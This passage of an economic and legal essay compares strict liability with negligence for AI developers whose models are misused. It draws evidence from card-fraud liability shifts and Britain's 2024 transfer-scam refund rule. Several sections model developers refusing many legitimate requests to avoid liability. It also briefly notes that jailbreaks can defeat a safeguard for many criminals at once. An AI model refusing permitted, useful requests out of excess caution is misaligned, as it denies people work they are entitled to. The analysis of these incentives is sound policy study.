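| Full liability | $40,000 | Buys it, refuses 5,000 requests | $4.66 million |
| Full liability | $60,000 | Refuses everything | $0 |
| Negligence, with a well-informed court | $60,000 | Buys it, refuses 5,000 requests | $4.64 million |

Full liability gives the best result in the table when good detection is cheap and the worst when it costs a little more. Negligence does well at the higher price because a court that knew all the figures would find the developer careless for not using the classifier. The developer would rather spend $60,000 and keep $35,000 of profit than pay for avoidable misuse. But a real court would have to learn that the classifier existed and how well it worked, and Shavell argues for strict liability because courts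 often cannot assess such things.

If the developer had to pay only a fiftieth of each loss, or $200, its share of the losses would match the fiftieth of the benefit that it collects. It would then refuse requests with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of misuse, which is the best threshold for society. However, it would pay at most $14,000 for the classifier, so the change that corrects its refusals also weakens its incentive to improve detection. All these figures are invented, but the record of online platforms offers some evidence of how much firms over-block in practice.

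### Would a subsidy solve the problem?

Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. With a general grant, the developer in the example would still refuse any request with more than a 0.01 per cent chance of misuse, because each answer could still lead to a $10,000 claim. Ramakrishnan replies that only a subsidy tied to particular answers would change which requests the developer refuses.

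A payment of $49 for each answer would work, because the developer would then collect the full $50. But the right payment differs from one request to the next. Code that repairs a hospital's computers may be worth thousands of dollars to other people, while a limerick may be worth almost nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks that setting such payments would take a lot of expertise and that no legislature is likely to try soon.

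Supporters can reply that a negligence rule requires much the same information. A court needs some idea of what an answer was worth to others to decide whether it was reasonable to answer the request. The court's task is easier in one way, because it considers only the cases that come before it. It can also dismiss a whole class of claims early by ruling that developers owe no duty of care in such cases. Ramakrishnan values this flexibility, but admits that courts may strike the wrong balance and that the cost of lawsuits could make even careful developers refuse too many requests.

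Supporters could also limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and apply negligence to ordinary uses such as writing emails and teaching programming. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw this line clearly. Strict liability would presumably cover a model that can attack a power grid by itself, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software. Defenders also need to find these weaknesses, and if many models can already do so, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers.

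Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes choosing between the liability rules for physical harm by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. The answers are mixed for misuse. A developer can reduce the risk of its model being used in an attack, but the losses are hard to insure because a new jailbreak can defeat the same safeguard for thousands of criminals at once.

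### What counts as careless

A negligence rule improves detection only if courts expect good detection. According to Choi, reasonable care usually means what a reasonably prudent person would do, so a developer cannot excuse itself by following industry practice if the whole industry is too lax. This partly answers Weil's complaint that courts would ask only whether developers followed established practices. However, courts don't expect developers to adopt research that is not yet well established, so a company could still wait for others to show that a new classifier works before using it.

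Choi thinks a different standard, customary care, may suit AI better while methods are changing fast. Courts apply it to doctors and lawyers, who meet it by following an accepted school of practice even if other experts disagree. It would let developers try different approaches, and courts could still hold them liable for obviously unacceptable conduct, especially if someone compiled a list of the worst practices. But it would give developers less reason to do better than their competitors, which is what Weil fears.

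Weil also objects that negligence law examines precautions but ignores the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do consider that decision. For example, a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, however carefully it makes the drug. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for releasing a model whose misuse it could not adequately control.

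Negligence law helps fraud victims least. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Someone tricked into making a bank transfer has usually suffered only that kind of loss. Choi also notes that people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm unless, for example, they increased the danger. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow more claims for purely economic loss when a model itself behaves like a criminal, as when an AI sales agent cheats a customer. That would not obviously cover a model that drafts emails for a human scammer. Unless the law changes further, a negligence rule would give developers little reason to catch scams. Judge-made strict liability would probably meet the same obstacle, so its supporters would need a statute.

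Choi also points to a case in which strict liability would fail to improve detection. Strict liability can force a developer to use what it knows about preventing harm, but if the developer doesn't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, liability only penalizes it. Supporters reply that the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to find out how. Choi adds that people who think AI is not ready for public release may prefer strict liability for the penalty alone.

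### Harms larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three levels of safety, and misuse or malfunction could cause $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each level would cost the developer on average under strict liability, and what it would cost society.

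| Safety measures | Their cost | Chance of disaster | Average cost to developer | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses basic measures because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, if advanced measures are enough to protect it from liability, they become its cheapest choice, because it then pays $50 million and no damages. Switching to advanced measures would halve the chance of disaster.

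Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt comprehensive measures, but on these figures the incentive seems too weak. If courts required comprehensive measures, complying would cost the developer $200 million, while choosing basic measures and risking bankruptcy would cost it only $60 million on average. Negligence therefore helps only up to a point because, as under strict liability, bankruptcy caps what the developer can lose. Weil's punitive damages are meant to get around that cap by charging developers for the risk of bankrupting losses in smaller cases, if enough of those cases reach court.

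### Liability and the search for evidence

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that every kind of liability can tempt developers not to investigate their models' risks. As in Jennifer Arlen's argument about monitoring, a victim's lawyer may use a developer's own records to show both that the model contributed to a crime and that the company knew of the danger. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation not to test their products. The problem is worse in AI because a few companies hold so much of the expertise, and outsiders depend on them to learn what the risks are.

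Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial remedy at best, even though victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. Proof that a company ignored a known danger can still lead to punitive damages and larger jury awards. Strict liability makes evidence of causation more costly to developers, because even a careful one must pay for harm it caused. It may also encourage developers to publish a model's weights, which leaves them with no logs of how criminals used it. Under a negligence rule, a court can at least treat such a risky choice as careless in itself.

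The best reply is that a developer that has to pay for misuse cannot reduce its bill without knowing how criminals get past its safeguards. Liability therefore both encourages and discourages private investigation. It does much less to encourage disclosure, which rarely saves the developer money and may help someone sue.

Laws could change this balance. a16z proposes protecting developers that promptly report failures of their models to a federal agency, much as US law protects reports of cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to find and disclose harm, or that don't employ independent experts to look for it. Another proposal would penalise a developer after a catastrophe if it lacked a safeguard that a comparable company already used and that might have prevented the harm. That would give companies a reason to copy one another's better classifiers, but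 not to be the first to build one.

Ramakrishnan concludes that such changes would not be enough, and that governments need to regulate developers before harm occurs. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. They are now appearing. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Ramakrishnan wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and that give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

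Weil objects to regulation because governments don't know which safeguards work best. That objection is weaker against a duty to investigate, because the developer could still choose how to detect misuse. Strict liability also doesn't have to replace other rules. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, would add strict liability for the most advanced models while leaving negligence claims and the powers of government agencies in place. Ramakrishnan would still object that a developer would have to pay when a criminal got past its safeguards, even if it had met every requirement and taken reasonable care, and would therefore refuse too many useful requests.

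## Card fraud when banks and merchants have to pay

Payment cards provide a long record of what intermediaries do when they have to pay for strangers' crimes. Most card thieves could not pay a court judgment, so the loss falls on the cardholder, the bank that issued the card or the merchant that accepted it. Laws and contracts have moved losses between these three several times since 1970. If liability improves detection, a party should catch more fraud after it becomes liable for the losses.

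### Who pays for a fraudulent payment

American law limits how much cardholders pay for fraud. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps a customer's liability for unauthorised payments at $50. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, sets limits that depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem. According to Douglass in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems*, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss pays at most $50, and one who takes longer pays at most $500. A customer who leaves fraudulent payments on a statement unreported for 60 days has no protection against later ones. Carelessness with the card does not raise these limits. Under the "zero liability" policies of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the customer normally pays nothing.

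The bank that issued a card has to absorb the loss from a fraudulent charge unless the card network's rules let it pass the loss on. Suppose a thief uses Maria's debit card number to order $400 headphones from an electronics shop's website. The shop's bank sends the request through the network to Maria's bank, which checks her balance, scores the payment for signs of fraud and approves it. Maria notices the charge a week later and reports it. Her bank refunds her $400 and sends a chargeback, a demand for the money, through the network to the shop's bank, which takes the $400 from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback, but it generally has to show that it checked the billing address and has proof that it delivered the goods there. The thief had the headphones sent elsewhere, so the shop loses both the headphones and the payment.

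If the thief had instead forged a copy of Maria's card and used it at the shop's counter, her bank would have borne the loss under the rules Douglass described in 2009. To avoid liability, the shop only had to swipe the card and get a signature.

Under both rules, someone who could have helped prevent fraud had little reason to do so. A cashier could have compared signatures, but the shop gained almost nothing by it. Online, Maria's bank knew her shopping habits but approved the payment anyway, and lost nothing by doing so. Douglass suspects that customers become careless too, and cites a Canadian survey in which 60 per cent did not shield their PINs when they thought nobody was watching. Making customers pay more might reduce fraud, but Douglass thinks this is unlikely to happen, because legislators favour consumer protection and the networks need people to trust their cards.

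### Cash machines in America and Britain

The best-known evidence that liability improves security comes from the computer scientist Ross Anderson. His account starts with a 1980 New York case in which Dorothy Judd disputed $800 of cash-machine withdrawals. Citibank replied that its systems were secure, so she must have made them, but the judge sided with her. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer.

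British banks had no such duty, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe the customer and learned of the theft only when the clerk confessed. Some technicians stole because they knew the bank would probably ignore complaints. When 2,000 customers sued 13 British institutions over £2 million of disputed withdrawals, the banks persuaded the court to split the action into small claims, as Anderson recalls in *Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age*. Two years later, the leader of the gang responsible for the thefts went to prison.

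Banks can learn about fraud from customers' complaints, but they have little reason to do so if they can dismiss them. Anderson noted that without central records of complaints, banks could not monitor patterns of fraud properly. In *Liability and Computer Security*, he describes a policeman who complained of six withdrawals and was tried for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had 150 to 200 other disputed transactions on its books and had investigated none of them.

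American banks, by contrast, installed video cameras in many of their cash machines after the refund rule, according to the journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*. Anderson put the cost of false claims at only about $15,000 a year for the average American bank, although British bankers had warned that such a rule would bring an avalanche of them. False claims are a larger problem now. A survey described in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) found that they made up 4.5 per cent of fraud dollars, about twice their share a year earlier.

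Later versions of the comparison go beyond the original evidence. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson wrote that American banks "suffered much less fraud" than British, Norwegian and Dutch banks while spending less on security, citing the 1993 survey. But that survey has no fraud rates or security budgets for comparing the countries. It is a collection of cases that Anderson gathered from former bank employees, criminals, victims' statements and published sources while advising customers who were suing British banks.

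The claim about spending relies mainly on one kind of equipment. British banks kept PINs in tamper-resistant hardware, whereas most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the hardware largely to cite it when fighting customers' claims. American banks could benefit only from the thefts it prevented, and most saw no point in buying it. This is good evidence that liability affects which precautions a bank chooses, but it does not show how much each country's banks spent in total. According to *Security Economics* (2012), the lower American spending puzzled Anderson for years, until the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them.

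In *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud*, Sullivan later estimated that the United States lost a larger share of card spending to fraud in 2006 than Britain, Australia, France or Spain. Sullivan attributed this partly to older card technology, the use of signatures and a highly developed internet economy. The estimate covers purchases as well as cash withdrawals and comes from a time when Britain had already adopted chip cards, so it does not refute Anderson. But it shows that two decades of refunding customers had not given America a low rate of card fraud. Anderson's cases are more convincing evidence for the narrower claim that banks investigate complaints better when they cannot blame the customer.

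### Scoring each payment

Transaction scoring is meant to stop a fraudulent payment while the shopper is still waiting, whereas a camera helps a bank resolve a dispute after the money has gone. The bank's computer compares each payment request with the customer's usual behaviour and with past frauds, using details such as the amount, the type of shop, the location and the time since the last purchase. It gives the request a score, and the bank approves payments below one threshold, refuses those above another and may check the rest with the customer.

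Early systems used hand-written rules, such as one that flagged several large purchases in a day. In 1992 HNC Software launched Falcon, which used a neural network trained on past payments that banks had labelled as legitimate or fraudulent. Banks pooled their records, so the model could learn from frauds against all of them. HNC later merged with the credit-scoring company FICO, which says Falcon protects more than two billion cards.

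*Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (Ghosh and Reilly, 1994) describes a test of a rival system at Mellon Bank. Ghosh and Reilly trained the system on labelled accounts and tested it on two months of later activity. It found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's rules, with a twentieth of the false positives. They estimated that it could reduce fraud losses by 20 to 40 per cent while giving investigators fewer cases to review. The system's developers ran the test themselves, but the bank thought well enough of the results to install it.

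Liability helps explain why banks wanted such systems, since every fraud they stopped at a shop counter saved them money. But Congress capped credit-card customers' losses in 1970, and banks paid a large share of fraud losses for more than twenty years before Falcon. They also needed electronic payment approval, cheap computing and large sets of labelled frauds before new methods could make each dollar spent on detection worth much more.

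Even a good fraud score produces many false positives, because fraud is rare. On the American debit networks that began with signature payments, about 120 in every 100,000 payments were fraudulent in 2023. If a bank flagged 500 of those 100,000 payments and caught half the fraud, it would stop 60 fraudulent payments and inconvenience customers making 440 legitimate ones.

The bank's threshold depends on who pays for fraud. A large American bank earned about 22 cents on a debit payment over these networks in 2023, and the average debit purchase was $46. If the bank had to bear the whole loss and cared only about this payment, it would refuse any purchase with more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of fraud. A merchant that had paid $32 for the goods would gain $14 from an honest sale and lose $32 on a fraudulent one, so it would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. In practice the bank is less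 strict because it also wants to keep its customers. But it still collects only a small share of the benefit from each sale, so it has a reason to refuse too many purchases, like the AI developer in the earlier example of over-blocking.

Merchants refuse good customers as well. Anderson cites a Visa survey suggesting that merchants turned away $4 of business for every $1 they lost to fraud, though some of the shoppers they refused probably bought the same thing elsewhere.

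### Who loses the money and who spends it

The Federal Reserve collects figures on debit-card fraud from large American banks. Its latest figures, in *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, are for 2023. Total fraud losses rose from $7.80 per $10,000 of purchases in 2011 to $17.60 in 2023. Multiplying these totals by each party's share gives the losses in the last two columns below.

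| Who bore the loss | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Loss per $10,000 of purchases, 2011 | Loss per $10,000 of purchases, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing banks | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | Under 2% | 21.8% | $0.10 | $3.80 |

Banks' own fraud losses stayed almost level while everyone else's rose steeply. Banks may have worked hardest on the fraud they had to pay for, but fraud may also have moved online, where merchants usually pay. The move online probably accounts for much of the change, since online and other remote purchases grew from 9.6 per cent of debit payments in 2009 to 34.4 per cent in 2023.

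Cardholders now bear more than a fifth of the losses, which is surprising because zero-liability policies are supposed to protect them. The headline figures do not show how many of these customers reported the fraud too late, how many had claims that the bank rejected, and how many never complained.

There is much less information about spending on fraud prevention. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023) proposed new limits on the fees that merchants pay large banks for each debit payment, including an increase in the allowance for fraud prevention from 1 cent to 1.3 cents, to match the median bank's costs. On an average purchase of $46, 1.3 cents is almost $3 per $10,000, compared with the $5 that banks lost to fraud. The Federal Reserve asks banks what they spend on prevention but does not ask merchants, which now bear the largest share of the losses, so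 the debit figures cannot show whether merchants' spending rose with their losses. An industry survey that Sullivan cites put merchants' total cost of online payment fraud, including lost sales and fraud management, at $3.3 billion in 2009, or 1.2 per cent of sales.

Under the fee limits, merchants reimburse large banks, on average, for the fraud losses that the banks are supposed to bear. A large bank may charge up to 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, before the allowance for fraud prevention. The Federal Reserve based the percentage on banks' fraud losses, which came to almost exactly 0.05 per cent in 2023. Banks still have an incentive to catch thieves, because each bank's fee does not depend on its own losses and the bank keeps any money it saves.

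*Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms* (Creti and Verdier, 2011) models a single card network that sets prices for shoppers and merchants. Merchants can invest in detecting fraud. Shifting losses to them gives them a reason to invest, but it also makes accepting cards less attractive. The network responds by changing its prices for both groups, because shoppers want cards that many merchants accept. Creti and Verdier show that the liability rule distorts prices in this way, and they compare the split of losses that earns the network the most with the split that is best for society.

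Suppose merchants will pay up to $2 in total to accept a $100 card payment, and fraud costs an average of 20 cents per payment. If the network moves that loss to merchants, it has to cut its fee from $2 to $1.80 to keep them. The average merchant pays the same as before but can now save money by catching fraud. A seller of expensive electronics, with average fraud losses of 80 cents, would pay $2.60 in fees and losses and might stop accepting cards.

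### The chip-card liability shift

A magnetic stripe carries the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next one. Europe adopted chips years before America did. To switch, American banks had to issue new cards and merchants had to buy new terminals, and neither gained much until the other acted.

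In October 2015 the American card networks introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves fraud losses to whichever party has not adopted a security measure. It covered counterfeit cards used in shops:

| Customer's genuine card | Merchant's terminal | Who pays for a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only or chip | Issuing bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant, through its bank |
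| Chip | Chip | Issuing bank |

Petrol stations eventually had until April 2021 to comply, because replacing the card readers in their pumps was expensive. The rule works like a negligence standard but doesn't require a trial. Everyone knew the required precaution in advance, and the networks could easily check whether a merchant had taken it. But the rule shares the weakness that Weil sees in negligence, because a merchant that had installed the terminal saved no money on counterfeit fraud by taking further precautions.

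Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had completed the upgrade was 76 per cent lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* found that in-person fraud across all cards fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. But fraud in remote purchases, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion over the same year, so total card fraud increased by about $400 million.

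Some of the increase in online fraud would have happened without chips, because people were shopping online more. The number of remote debit payments grew by almost 18 per cent a year between 2009 and 2019. If remote fraud had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $4 billion in 2016. The actual figure was more than $500 million higher, and that excess is about three-quarters of the fall in in-person fraud. This is a rough estimate from a single year, and it assumes that in-person fraud would otherwise have stayed level, but it suggests that fraud moving online cancelled much of the early gain. The move also shifted losses from issuing banks, which had usually borne the losses from counterfeit cards, to merchants, which usually bear those from online fraud.

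In 2008 Anderson wrote in *Failures on fraud* that Europe's move to chip cards had reduced some types of fraud while others grew rapidly. One problem was that banks did not bear the full cost of their own choices. Anderson and two colleagues examined the most popular British card terminals in 2007 and found them easy to tamper with. A bank saved millions by giving its merchants cheap terminals, but thieves could use those terminals to copy cards issued by many other banks. Making banks liable as a group does not give each bank enough reason to protect the others' customers.

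### 3-D Secure

The networks also tried to use liability to make online payments safer. Their system, 3-D Secure, appeared to shoppers as Verified by Visa or Mastercard SecureCode. In its early form, a shopper at a participating website typed a password into a small window, and the issuing bank checked it. If the payment turned out to be fraudulent, the bank bore the loss instead of the merchant.

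This gave merchants a strong reason to adopt the system, but the issuing banks had much less reason to promote it. A bank that persuaded its customers to enrol would annoy some of them and take on losses that merchants had been paying. Douglass found adoption surprisingly low in America in 2009, and reported that merchants had angered shoppers by trying to make them enrol.

3-D Secure spread widely elsewhere. Anderson called it perhaps the most successful authentication protocol ever, despite its poor technical design. He attributed its success to the lower fees and better liability terms that merchants received. The password window was vulnerable to phishing, in which criminals imitate a genuine page to steal what people type. It also taught customers to enter bank passwords while visiting shops' websites. The German payment company Sofort later benefited from this habit by asking shoppers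 for their banking PIN and a one-time code, then using them to log in to the shoppers' bank accounts. Later versions of 3-D Secure send the bank more data about each purchase, so the bank can assess the risk of fraud and often approve the payment without a password.

The liability shift rewarded merchants for adopting a particular system, whether or not it was the best way to stop fraud. An AI law that protected any developer with an approved misuse classifier could have the same flaw.

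In many countries, the banks then passed their new losses on to customers. As Anderson describes it, they told customers who disputed a payment that someone had used their password, so they must have been negligent. The loss had moved from the merchant, which could refuse a suspicious order, to the customer, who could do little about a badly designed system. American law made it harder for banks to do this, because a customer's carelessness does not raise the limits on their liability in Regulation E. British customers once had similar protection for cheques, because an 1882 law stopped banks from charging them for forged signatures. When online banking arrived, British banks wrote terms that made customers liable for any payment the bank said was authorised with their password.

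## The British rule that made banks refund transfer scams

The card rules deal mainly with payments that the cardholder never approved. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim is tricked into making the transfer, and for years many British victims had to bear the loss themselves. British victims lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims. The refund rule is the most direct recent test of whether firms detect more crime when they have to pay for the losses.

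### Who pays under the rule

Many large banks had followed a voluntary code since 2019. These banks promised to refund their own customers unless the customers had been careless, while the firm that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing. Before the new rule, members of the code refunded 64 per cent of their customers' losses and other firms refunded 16 per cent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), carried out for Britain's payments regulator.

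The new rule applies to every firm that offers accounts on Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, and a similar rule covers large same-day transfers. The victim's bank must normally refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can then collect half of the refund from the firm that received the money. It may deduct up to £100. It may also refuse customers who were grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, unless they were especially vulnerable to the scam. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

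Suppose a criminal posing as a builder persuades Priya to send him £6,100. Her bank deducts £100, refunds £6,000 and collects £3,000 from the criminal's bank. The criminal's bank resembles an AI developer more than Priya's bank does, because its customer is the criminal, while the victim is not a customer who could leave. The rule is close to strict liability, since each bank owes its half however good its detection was. But every transfer goes to a particular account, so Priya does not have to prove in court which bank the criminal used.

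The rule changed firms' incentives unequally:

| Firm | Usual share of a refund before | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, if in the old code | All | Half |
| Victim's bank, if outside the code | None | Half |
| Firm that received the money | None | Half |

If liability leads firms to detect scams better, they should have done the most about incoming scam money, and firms outside the code should have changed more than its members.

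### A before-and-after comparison

The regulator used its legal powers to collect monthly figures from 23 firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments. Frontier Economics interviewed 25 organisations, including 11 payment firms, and received 15 replies to a survey. It compared losses between April and December 2023 with losses in the first year of the rule, and treated the first nine months of 2024 separately because firms already knew the final terms and were preparing for them. It dated each scam by the day the victim sent the money. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months would not look low merely because victims had had less time to report.

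The estimate comes from a simple equation:

monthly losses = a + b × (preparation period) + c × (rule in force) + summer adjustments

Each term in brackets is 1 in the months it describes and 0 in all others, so a is the normal level of losses before the rule and c is the change after it took effect. The equation includes summer adjustments because losses peak then. The estimated value of c is a fall of £6.1 million a month, or 21 per cent, which is £73 million a year. If the preparation period started three months earlier, the estimated fall would be £7.0 million a month, and if it started three months later, £5.5 million. Over the same period, the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

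The comparison has no control group. The rule applied to all firms at once, and Frontier Economics judged other countries too different from Britain to serve as one. Other changes may explain part of the fall. In the same month, a new law let firms hold suspicious payments for longer, and the regulator extended a check that the payee's name matches the account to more firms. The largest banks already ran this check, so extending it probably mattered less.

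The rule may have prevented more than £73 million of scams a year. Online payments were growing and criminals were getting better AI tools, so losses might have risen without it. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule was a key driver of the fall in losses and at least partly responsible for it, but the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, attributed the whole fall to its policy when it announced the results.

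### Where losses fell most

Before the rule, the firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to all their incoming payments, as the firms with the best records. The five worst firms then cut their rates of incoming scam money by 52 to 94 per cent. The five best cut theirs by 23 per cent at most, and some did not cut them at all. The pattern was similar for outgoing scams, where the five worst firms cut their rates by 43 to 88 per cent, while results at the five best ranged from a fall of 36 per cent to a rise of 64 per cent.

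Firms with the most scams had the most to pay, so this pattern is what we would expect if liability led firms to prevent scams. However, a firm with unusually bad figures in one period will often have better ones in the next by chance, and a firm with weak controls can improve quickly by copying others. Chance is unlikely to explain such large falls at all five of the worst firms, but copying could explain part of them.

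The interviews help to separate these explanations. One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that its yearly losses could have risen from a small amount to £15 million or £20 million under the rule. Its chief executive led a review of every control against transfer scams, and the firm said reducing this financial risk was "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were later about half the forecast, even though it was handling many more payments.

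Members of the code said the rule had not fundamentally changed how they dealt with outgoing scams, because they were already paying for those. They said it had a larger effect on how they dealt with incoming money. A large bank said the equal split gave its fraud staff "more ammunition" when they asked for funds to find mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. The bank said it might have turned to mule accounts eventually, but without the rule it would not have made major changes during another large project.

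Firms had reasons besides liability to act against scams. Even before the rule, members of the code generally received scam money at lower rates than other firms, although the code did not make them pay for it. Firms also mentioned wanting to protect customers, keep their trust and avoid the cost of handling claims.

### Publishing figures had little effect

A year earlier, in October 2023, the regulator had begun publishing how much each of the 14 largest banking groups refunded and how much scam money its customers sent and received. It hoped that customers would avoid the worst banks and that the banks would want to protect their reputations.

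Most of Frontier Economics' interviewees did not mention these figures until asked. Firms used them mainly to compare themselves with rivals and to inform discussions among senior managers. Data on current account switching showed no clear sign that banks with poor results lost more customers than others. A few smaller firms worried about bad press or closer attention from supervisors. As one interviewee put it, "Nobody wants to be on that list", but regulation was always going to matter more.

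The two policies overlapped in time, so this contrast relies mostly on what firms said about their motives. It still suggests that requiring AI developers only to publish how much misuse they found would give them a weaker reason to find more, especially if the victims were not their paying customers.

### What firms built

Of the 23 firms, 20 reported doing more work on their own systems for monitoring outgoing payments and profiling customers, often with machine learning. Around 15 changed the warnings customers see before they pay, and eight introduced holds on risky payments. The firm whose chief executive led the review built new machine-learning models and a system that holds a suspicious payment until an investigator releases it. Firms also began screening new customers more strictly and freezing suspected mule accounts sooner.

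Some of the most useful measures relied on people. Victims of romance and investment scams often refuse to believe a warning, and staff may need several long phone calls to persuade them, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". One large bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid staff to do this, and also bought new detection technology. By 2025 it was detecting 53 per cent of scam money before the payment went through, up from about 37 per cent in 2021. Another bank changed its app to show customers whether a call is really from the bank, and added new detection rules for impersonation scams. Reports of criminals impersonating the bank fell by more than 70 per cent. These are the banks' own figures, and the first bank began its programme well before the rule.

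Transfer scams are still hard to detect because the customer behaves normally and a transfer carries less information than a card payment. One firm described prevention of small purchase scams as "almost non-existent", because alerts on every small payment to a stranger would overwhelm its staff.

Firms also still share little real-time information about criminals. A small firm complained that when it blocked fraudsters, they opened accounts elsewhere. Some interviewees said work on the refund rule had delayed an industry project to share fraud data. This fits Weil's concession that liability does little to provide public goods.

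The British evidence cannot settle the dispute about over-blocking, because nobody knows how many legitimate payments the new controls stopped. Firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on false positives or delayed payments, although one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". The total number of Faster Payments grew by 12 per cent in the rule's first year, so the controls did not drive customers away in large numbers, but banks may still have harmed some customers by wrongly freezing their accounts.

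### Why claims rose while scams fell

In June 2026, three weeks before the evaluation appeared, the banks' trade body UK Finance reported that consumers' claims for domestic Faster Payments scams had risen 20 per cent, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. This rise seems to contradict a fall of 21 per cent.

Frontier Economics explains this mostly by the delay between a scam and its appearance in the data. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the victim sent the money. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months, on average, to report them, so many of the investment claims that banks closed in 2025 came from scams that predated the rule.

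This cannot be the whole explanation, because even without investment scams, UK Finance's claims were 21 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The evaluation's own data show a 20 per cent rise when sorted by claim date. The match suggests that both sets of figures describe the same events, but it does not explain why claims should grow if scams have become less costly. Romance scams, which victims also report late, may account for some of the difference. The evaluation's figure for late 2025 is also partly a projection from July to September, when losses tend to be high.

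The main measure leaves out scams that take more than six months to come to light, so a shift towards those scams would also look like a fall. The 21 per cent is therefore best read as an estimate for scams that victims notice fairly quickly. It also covers only one year, and criminals were adapting by its end. The number of scam payments fell from 39,600 a month before the rule to an average of 34,700 after it, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Many of these were small purchase scams. Some firms said criminals had begun asking victims for several small payments, because a single large one was more likely to trigger an alert.

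### Displacement and the net benefit

Losses from scams that the rule does not cover grew. Consumers' losses on transfers to foreign accounts were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the regulator had settled the rule, and most of it is already included in the main figures. Fraud that customers did not authorise, such as the use of stolen cards, stayed close to £700 million a year.

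The increase in foreign transfers equals more than half of the £73 million fall at home. Most of the people interviewed believed that criminals had moved at least some of their activity, but nobody could measure how much. Frontier Economics therefore calculated the net benefit with and without displacement:

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Extra costs to firms, apart from refunds | −44 to −56 |
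| **Net benefit from these two effects** | **+17 to +29** |
| Scams that victims report late, if they fell at the same rate | +18 |
| Growth in foreign scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with all four effects** | **−4 to +8** |

The costs are rough estimates from 17 firms. Where a firm could not say how much of an expense was due to the policies, the consultancy assumed 50 per cent for the low figure and 80 per cent for the high one. The table also leaves out the cost to customers of delays and extra checks, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that forecast from the first net benefit gives a result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

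The extra £39 million a year that victims receive because of higher refund rates is a transfer from firms, not a gain to society, because refunds don't themselves prevent scams. But scams fell, which saved firms about as much as the higher refund rates cost them, so their total refund bill did not rise. Firms also spent an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detection and prevention. At the new refund rate of 65 per cent, preventing £73 million of scams saves firms about £47 million, which roughly covers this spending. At the 16 per cent that firms outside the code used to refund, preventing the same amount would have saved only about £12 million. These figures fit the earlier model of detection spending.

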